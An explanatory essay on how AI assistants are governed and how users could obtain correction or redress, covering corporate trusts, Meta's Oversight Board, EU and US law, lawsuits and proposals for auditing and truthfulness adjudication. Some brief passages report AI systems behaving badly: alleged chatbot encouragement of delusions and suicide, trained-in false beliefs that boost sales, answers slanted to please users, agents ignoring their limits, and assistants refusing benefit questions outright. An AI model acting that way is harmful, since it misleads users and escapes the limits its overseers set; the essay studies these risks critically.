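At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds much of that power. Its trustees own no stake in the company, but a special class of stock lets them elect directors, eventually a majority of the board. They can replace directors who ignore a safety problem. They can't order the company to withdraw a model, and they don't hear appeals from users. According to Anthropic's 2023 description of the trust, a large enough supermajority of stockholders can also weaken it by changing its rules without the trustees'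 consent, even though the trust is meant to restrain those investors.

Under a restructuring that took effect in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove the directors of the OpenAI company. Under terms that Delaware's attorney general announced at the time, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also require safety measures and even halt a release. This gives the committee much more formal power than METR or Transluce has. But when the new structure began, every foundation director except Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, also sat on the company's board, so the directors were largely overseeing themselves.

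Directors can also set rules for how models behave, and both companies publish such rules. Claude's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec describe what each developer wants its models to do when, for example, a user asks about a contested political question. Publishing the rules makes it easier to complain because a user can point to the passage an answer seems to violate. But neither document entitles a user to a ruling or a remedy, and each developer can rewrite its own document.

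Regulators may be able to enforce such promises where users can't. US consumer protection law forbids companies to deceive customers, so a company that publishes a rule and knowingly ignores it risks a claim of deception. It would be much harder to punish a company that tried in good faith to make its model follow the rule and failed.

### What Meta's Oversight Board can correct

The nearest tested example of an outside appeals body at a technology company is Meta's Oversight Board, which began hearing cases in 2020. People who disagree with Meta's decision to remove or leave up a post on Facebook or Instagram can appeal to the board after exhausting Meta's own process. The board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta unless carrying them out would break the law, but Meta can reject its policy recommendations.

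In 2023 Meta's Oversight Board received about 400,000 appeals and issued 53 decisions, roughly one for every 7,500 appeals. It overturned Meta in about 90% of those decisions. The board chooses its cases, and many of these concerned posts on which Meta had already admitted a mistake, so the 90% figure doesn't mean that Meta gets most decisions wrong. If only a tenth of the appeals had merit, Meta was wrong in about 40,000 of the appealed cases, and the board overturned about 48 of them, or 0.12%.

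The board therefore can't do much for individual users, and it matters mainly if its decisions change how Meta treats everyone else. A case from Cambodia shows how far its power extends. In January 2023 the country's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his political opponents with violence in a video on Facebook, and Meta left it up because it considered the video newsworthy. Meta removed the video after the board overruled it in June, but declined the board's recommendation to suspend Hun Sen's accounts for six months.

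Meta pays for the board through a trust that it cannot revoke, and it cannot dismiss members for rulings it dislikes. These terms protect board members better than METR's arrangement protects its staff. But the trust's money will eventually run out, and Meta decides whether to add more. Meta can also bypass the board by changing its policies. When Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech and announced the end of its US fact-checking programme in January 2025, the board complained that the company had acted hastily and departed from its usual procedure.

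### A wrong answer or a closed account

A user who gets a wrong answer from ChatGPT or Claude can click a thumbs-down button and leave a comment. This may help the developer improve the model, but the user has no right to a correction or even a reply. People who lose their accounts are somewhat better off, because OpenAI and Anthropic both accept appeals against bans. But each company's own staff decide the appeals, so appealing is more like asking a judge to reconsider than going to a higher court.

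European law gives people stronger rights when a system makes a decision about them. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, generally forbids fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects unless the law authorises the decision, the person has explicitly consented or a contract requires it. In the last two cases, the person can demand human intervention and contest the outcome.

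In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice read Article 22 broadly in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The court held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A company that uses an assistant to rank job applicants therefore can't necessarily avoid Article 22 by having a recruiter approve the ranking. But if an assistant wrongly tells someone that they don't qualify for a benefit, they probably have no claim under the article, because nobody has decided anything about them.

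Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision that significantly affects them. High-risk uses include hiring and access to public benefits. Under the act as passed in 2024, this right applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the latest. The proposal did not change the date of Article 86, but it would delay the provisions that define a high-risk system, so employers could argue that the right doesn't yet apply to any system. The organisation that made the decision, not the developer of the AI system, has to give the explanation, and Article 86 doesn't require anyone to change the decision.

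The GDPR lets people demand the correction of inaccurate personal data, including in an AI assistant's answers about them. In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint because ChatGPT kept giving the wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could block the information but not correct it. A statistical agency can replace a wrong figure in a table, but a language model has no such table, so even a successful complaint may only get the information blocked.

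### Laws on safety and lawsuits over harm

American states have concentrated on rarer and more serious dangers than wrong answers about benefits. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the law protects employees who report dangers. It also forbids developers to make materially false statements about whether they are following their frameworks, which gives the frameworks a legal force that Claude's constitution and the Model Spec lack.

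New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation. That is at most 0.2% of such a developer's revenue. If hiding an incident protected a $5 million contract, a first fine wouldn't deter a developer that cared only about profit, even if it was certain to be caught, though bad publicity and other lawsuits might.

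Incident reports also don't necessarily give the public a track record. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law and requires the state to publish an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027. The summary may show whether incidents are becoming more common, but it won't help anyone choose between two assistants.

Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How strict the audits are will depend heavily on who selects and pays the auditors, because an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient.

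An experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how large this effect can be. Factories there normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how researchers randomly assigned some factories to a system that allocated auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Auditing AI companies will also be harder, because a smokestack reading is easier to recheck than a judgment about whether a safety framework is adequate.

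Lawsuits deal with harms that have already happened. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did in June. Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for young people and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

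Unlike evaluators, an attorney general can ask a court to order OpenAI to hand over internal documents, pay penalties or change its product. The company can't dismiss the attorney general, and taxpayers cover the costs. But the process is slow, and a model may be out of use long before a court rules on it. Most attorneys general are also elected politicians, who may choose cases that attract attention over cases about common but dull errors.

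### The government as overseer

The US federal government has shown it can stop a developer within days. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

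The case for such a power is serious. Advanced models can break into real computer systems, as Anthropic's incident reports show, and a government that discovers a dangerous ability after release may be too late to keep it from criminals or hostile states. An evaluator that can only publish its concerns is no substitute. But whoever can withdraw a model can also misuse that power, and a developer can hardly contest a decision unless it knows what standard it failed to meet. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information on its framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

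Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has at least reached the courts. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can cause a company to lose military contracts. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

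This argument has some force, because Musk's changes to Grok gave armies good reason to worry that a supplier could alter or restrict a system they rely on. But the Pentagon could have addressed that concern by buying from another company, without labelling Anthropic a danger. In August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear its case, and the ruling against it still stood in mid-November.

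The courts are therefore checking the government to some extent, though they had not settled the dispute months after it began. Congress could also investigate once Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. Developers who watched a rival lose its models for 19 days may make their assistants gentler on the administration, and neither the courts nor Congress can easily detect this. Researchers could look for it by giving models matched stories about different governments, much as Finke and Casper did with AI companies.

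## Proposals for assistants with institutional safeguards, and the case against them

Someone who gets a wrong answer from an AI assistant about a benefit or a tax rule generally has no right to a correction. Researchers have proposed ways to change this, or to change who writes the rules that assistants follow. Most of these proposals have not been implemented, so the case for them rests more on comparisons with older institutions than on results.

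### Certifying and judging truthfulness

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, proposed holding AI systems to a higher standard of truthfulness than people. They prefer to test whether a system's statements are true rather than whether the system is honest, because an honest system can still say false things that it believes. If false claims about a product increase sales, for example, training could produce a system that believes the claims and so passes an honesty test. Since no system can always be right, they would penalise only "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems at the time should have been able to recognise as too likely to be false.

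A certifier would test whole systems before release. It would need extensive access to each system and a way to ensure the developer didn't later swap in a different one. An adjudicator would rule on individual challenged statements, and would need a record of what the assistant said and in what context. To decide whether a falsehood was negligent, the adjudicator could ask whether similar systems would have done better. It shouldn't make allowances for a weak system, because that would reward companies for releasing weak ones. Software could check any mildly suspicious statement, while a panel of experts or a jury examined a few in depth.

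Since 2021, testing has advanced much further than adjudication. Organisations such as Full Fact and Artificial Analysis test deployed assistants and publish the results, a practice Evans and colleagues suggested as a complement to certifiers and adjudicators. But no recognised body seems to rule on whether a particular answer was a negligent falsehood.

### Rules that the public writes

Anthropic trains its models to follow a written constitution, but it writes the constitution itself. Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, proposes that each country's public should write one, and that developers of the most advanced models should have to train those models on it. The government would first educate people about AI and collect their ideas through hearings and consultations. A smaller group of experts and representatives would then draft the text in private, so that they could bargain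 freely, and the public would ratify it, perhaps in a referendum. A special court would hear complaints that a system had violated the constitution, and later models would learn from its rulings. Developers might get some protection from lawsuits if they complied, or be fined if they didn't.

Abiri calls this a thought experiment. For users, the court is probably its weakest part. Developers can't retrain a deployed model after every ruling, so the rulings would mostly shape future models. Someone who won a case might get nothing from it. Evans and colleagues warn against relying heavily on precedent to decide what is true, because an early mistake could persist for years. The two proposals are compatible if precedent settles questions of value, such as when an assistant should refuse a request, and current evidence settles questions of fact.

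Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project have tried a small version of public rule-making. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes an experiment in which 1,002 US adults proposed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers divided the participants into two groups by how they had voted, then scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to qualify. One that 86% of each group agreed with would score 0.74 and qualify. One that 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller group agreed with would score only 0.38, even though about three-quarters of all participants agreed with it.

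*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, but the scoring prevents the larger group from simply outvoting the smaller one. The scoring also excludes whatever the groups disagree about, so the resulting constitution offers the least guidance on divisive questions.

A model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias across nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's, and did equally well on language and mathematics. But Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely the model followed the constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that earlier research hadn't examined how far such models follow particular principles. The researchers ran the process and chose which statements to remove, and the experiment didn't oblige Anthropic to use the result in its products.

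### Publicly owned assistants

*Apertus* (2025) presents a publicly supported model from the Swiss AI Initiative, which involves the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The training recipes are public, according to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), so outsiders can study how the model was trained.

A public owner has no share price to protect, but a minister might care as much about an assistant's answers on government policy as Musk did about Grok's. A publicly owned assistant would therefore need protection from ministers, as a public broadcaster does. Open release gives some protection, because people who have downloaded a model can keep using it if the owner changes the next version. But open release also makes errors harder to correct, because many organisations can run copies, and perhaps none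 of them will know who received a wrong answer or have a duty to tell that person.

People also have to want to use a public assistant. In one set of comparisons in *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the small version of the new model scores several points higher than its predecessor. The comparisons otherwise include only fairly small open models, such as versions of Google's Gemma, so they provide little evidence of how Apertus compares with the leading commercial assistants.

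### Overseers who may fail

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, assumes that the people who oversee AI will often lack the skill or the motive to do it well. He draws on democratic theory, which holds that institutions become more trustworthy when their designers plan for officials to fail. Laux's six principles, which he wrote mainly for public bodies, are that overseers should:

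- justify their role with evidence that they can do it
- serve for limited periods
- make decisions in groups
- have limited powers
- answer to courts or appeal bodies
- disclose how they work

The principles can conflict. Replacing auditors regularly guards against leniency, but new auditors take time to become competent. Group decisions also need enough people. A draft of the EU's AI Act required two people to confirm certain biometric identifications, but Laux points out that two are too few for pooling their judgements to improve accuracy much. If each reviewer is right 80% of the time and they err independently, two will disagree in 32% of cases and have no way to settle it. The majority of three such reviewers will be right in about 90% of cases.

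### A wrong benefits rule, step by step

Suppose a government raises the savings limit for a disability benefit from £10,000 to £16,000, and an assistant keeps giving the old limit for six weeks. In that time, 40,000 people ask it about the benefit, and 4,000 of them have savings between the two limits. They qualify, but the assistant tells them they don't, so they never apply.

| Step | Does it exist? | Is it feasible? | Does it conflict with privacy? |
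|---|---|---|---|
| Log the answer, date and model version | Partly, in stored chats | Yes | Seriously, since chats reveal illness and savings |
| Take a complaint | Feedback buttons, with no right to a reply | Yes | Little, since users choose what to share |
| Review it outside the product team | Not for ordinary answers | Yes, if reviewers can see the records | Somewhat |
| Correct the assistant | Yes, if the developer chooses | Usually | Little |
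| Notify the people affected | Not routinely | Partly | Seriously, since someone or something must search the chats |
| Publish the error in a register | Not as a standard practice | Yes | Little, since entries need no names |
| Impose a penalty | Only through general laws and lawsuits | Yes, with a regulator or court | Somewhat, if the evidence is in chats |

Shavell's argument for appeals depends on people knowing when they have been wronged, and very few of these 4,000 would. If 1% find out and half of those complain, the developer receives 20 complaints.

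The complaints will also be a misleading sample of the assistant's errors. If the assistant had given too high a limit, ineligible people would have applied, and the benefits office would have revealed the mistake by turning them down. People whom the assistant wrongly discourages don't apply, so they never hear from the office. A developer that fixed only the errors users reported could therefore end up with an assistant that discourages too many eligible people. Where nobody checks the answers later, the bias probably runs the other way, towards answers that please users. Still, 20 complaints may be enough to reveal a mistake if someone notices that they all concern the same limit.

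An auditor doesn't have to wait for complaints, but a random sample of all conversations would probably miss this error. If one conversation in 10,000 is about the benefit, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including one. The auditor would have a much better chance by checking 50 conversations about the benefit soon after the rule changes. Even if only one in ten mentions the savings limit, the chance of finding the error is over 99%. To avoid reading private chats, the auditor could put test questions to the assistant whenever a rule changes, though these might not resemble what claimants ask.

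*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) sets out what credible review would need. A company's appeals unit would be separate from the rest of the business and work to published deadlines, and users could then go to an outside ombudsman, tribunal or regulator. Reviewers would have guaranteed access to the records, and the company couldn't reject an appeal by ignoring it.

In the benefits case, a reviewer could find the correct limit in minutes by reading the regulations. Deciding whether the error was negligent would take longer. The developer would have little excuse if the new limit had been on the government's website for weeks and most rival assistants gave it, but would have a good excuse if the website still showed the old limit. Comparison with rivals doesn't work if they all made the same mistake, and Evans and colleagues suggest that evaluators could then build their own system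 as a benchmark.

Correcting the assistant helps only people who ask later. To notify just the 4,000, the developer would have to work out from private chats how much each person had saved. A less intrusive option would be to have software find everyone who asked about the benefit, without any employee reading the chats, and send all 40,000 the same short correction. About 36,000 people would get a message they didn't need, which seems a small drawback. If 60% of users have stored chats and half of those read the message, 1,200 of the 4,000 would learn that they can apply, compared with 40 who would have found out anyway.

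The developer can't notify people who delete their chats or use the assistant without an account. It could offer them a digitally signed copy of each answer, so they could later prove what the assistant told them without the developer storing it. A public register might also reach some of them through charities and journalists. Abiri wants such a register to list appeals, their outcomes and the changes that follow. It should also give the number of answers checked, so thorough developers don't look worse than careless ones.

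A fine for every wrong answer could leave some users with worse advice or none, because the developer might make its assistant refuse all questions about benefits. It would be better to fine developers for failing to look for errors or for leaving known ones uncorrected. Neither fine would repay a claimant who had lost six weeks of income. That claimant would need compensation or a right to backdate the claim.

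### Whether accuracy and competition are enough

A developer that spends money on reviewing complaints has less to spend on making its assistant more accurate. Suppose an assistant gives a million answers about benefits each year and 2% of them are wrong. Halving the error rate would prevent 10,000 errors a year and protect people who would never have complained. A review process that corrects 500 answers helps at most 500 people, and only after the assistant has misled them. On these numbers, a developer that cares about claimants should improve the model first.

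This argument is largely right for ordinary advice, and is a good reason to prefer audits to individual appeals. But the developer has to find errors before it can fix them. In the benefits case, 20 complaints or an audit of 50 answers would reveal a fault that affects everyone who asks about the limit, so procedure is partly a way to improve accuracy. Better accuracy also does not restrain an owner who wants to change the answers.

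Competition might discipline developers better than any regulator. Someone who dislikes ChatGPT can switch to Claude within a minute. Courts and benefits offices need appeals largely because people can't switch to a rival. Companies that fear losing customers can also act faster than officials, and relying on competition doesn't require giving a public body power over what assistants say.

But people leave over faults they can see, and the 4,000 claimants saw none. Evans and colleagues add that research on truthful systems helps every developer, so no single company has enough reason to pay for it. The benefits of being able to trust what AI systems say also extend well beyond one company's customers. They compare this to corruption, which remains common in many countries even though customers would presumably prefer honest companies. Competition would work better if an independent body published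 how often each assistant misstated benefits rules, so this objection is partly an argument for public audits.

### Whether oversight would be real

Oversight can win trust without achieving anything. Abiri cites research in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang, who found that legal form alone, without independent courts or guaranteed rights, made policies, including online censorship, seem more legitimate. A developer could exploit this by setting up a review board that changes nothing, which Abiri calls "legitimacy-washing". In *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) similarly fault companies that adopt ethical principles and carry on as before. Even sincere overseers may come to depend on the company they oversee. Bad oversight could then be worse than none, because it would make people less careful.

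This objection is hard to dismiss, because job applicants valued an appeal without knowing whether it worked. But it supports testing overseers more than abolishing them. An outsider could slip 100 answers with known errors into the reviewers' caseload and publish how many the reviewers caught. Abiri's conditions would also help, because a company that can't choose the cases or withhold the records has fewer ways to make a review meaningless. The experiment with auditors in Gujarat suggests that capture depends heavily on who chooses and pays the auditors.

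Amugongo and colleagues think trust grows from long-term relationships with communities, so better audits alone would probably not satisfy them. For an assistant that advises on benefits, claimants' groups could help choose the auditors' questions. That would be worth doing even if it didn't increase trust, because claimants know which rules people misunderstand.

### Whether official standards would lead to censorship

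A government that controlled a truth adjudicator could use it to silence critics. One ruling could change what an assistant tells millions of people in private conversations, where few would notice what was missing. Officials can also make honest mistakes. In mid-2020, an assistant that correctly described COVID-19 as airborne would have contradicted much official advice.

Evans and colleagues suggest several defences against this danger. An assistant could express almost any view if it made clear that the view was uncertain or disputed. Adjudicators would revise their rulings as evidence changed, and there could be several of them, so that no single body decided what counted as true. But a government or company would then have more bodies to try to capture. In *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done to love*, Alglave (2026) opposes imposing "sources of truth" and would let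 people choose the sources their personal assistants rely on.

These defences might not withstand a determined government, so it seems safer to limit what an adjudicator can rule on. For example, an adjudicator could rule on what the savings limit for a benefit is, because the law sets the limit and such a ruling gives the state little new power over opinion. It should not rule on whether the limit is fair. The drawback is that nobody could penalise a developer for slanted political answers, although researchers and journalists could still expose them.

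### Whether one rulebook could suit everyone

Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026), in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, asked 1,649 US adults how an assistant should handle ten dilemmas. In one, a user with little money saved has had a bad day at work and wants a resignation letter. The assistant can write it immediately or talk through the user's finances first. The researchers inferred from these choices which of five values mattered most to each person. Safety came first for 32.6% of participants, honesty for 22.6%, autonomy for 19.2%, helpfulness for 18.1% and equity for 7.6%. Whichever value a single rulebook put first, at least two-thirds of participants would have chosen another. None of the 23 AI models in the comparison put autonomy or helpfulness first.

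Mitic and colleagues think a few distinct rulebooks would serve people better. They multiply the weight a person gives each value by the weight the model gives it, add up the results and compare the total with the best achievable one. The average shortfall was 0.140 if each person could pick the best of the 23 models for them, but only 0.074 if they could pick between a model devoted entirely to honesty and one devoted entirely to autonomy.

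This formula favours extreme models. Suppose someone gives autonomy a weight of 30%, honesty 25% and the other three values 15% each. A model that puts all its weight on autonomy scores 0.30 for this person, while a model with exactly the same weights as theirs scores 0.22. Few people would want the first model. The researchers acknowledge that the size of the advantage depends on the formula.

The disagreement is real, though, and it is a good argument against requiring every assistant in a country to follow one constitution, but a weak one against audits and corrections. People who disagree about the resignation letter can still agree that an assistant should give the right savings limit and that its developer should tell them if it didn't.

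### Advice, decisions and actions

The right safeguards also depend on what the assistant is doing. If someone asks about the savings limit out of curiosity, published accuracy tests and the freedom to switch are probably enough, and keeping records of the chat would harm privacy more than it would help. If the person is deciding whether to apply, the case for targeted audits and notices is much stronger, but a right to appeal adds little because they are unlikely to know that anything went wrong.

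Suppose instead that the benefits office uses the assistant to reject claims. Claimants then know the office has turned them down, and they can't go to a competitor. They should get a specific reason and an appeal to someone with the time and authority to change the decision. The worry about official truth matters less here, since the state is making the decision anyway, but the worry about capture matters more. An office that hears appeals against itself has a reason to reject them, so the final appeal should go to an outside body.

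An AI agent that manages someone's claim might act on an outdated limit and withdraw an application that would have succeeded. Alglave considers a similar case, in which a grandmother uses an agent to renew her passport. The agent would use only the documents it needed, check the application against the official requirements and send it only to the passport office. It couldn't quietly expand its own powers. If the system failed, people would process the application by hand. She would also have a practical way to challenge a rejection or get an error corrected. Alglave warns that even fixed limits on an agent are hard to enforce today, because language models can fail to follow their instructions.

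The limits on a benefits agent should therefore not depend on the model following instructions. The office's own software could block the withdrawal of a claim until the claimant confirms it separately, and keep the claim open for another two weeks. The claimant could then reverse a mistaken withdrawal without having to prove why the agent made it.
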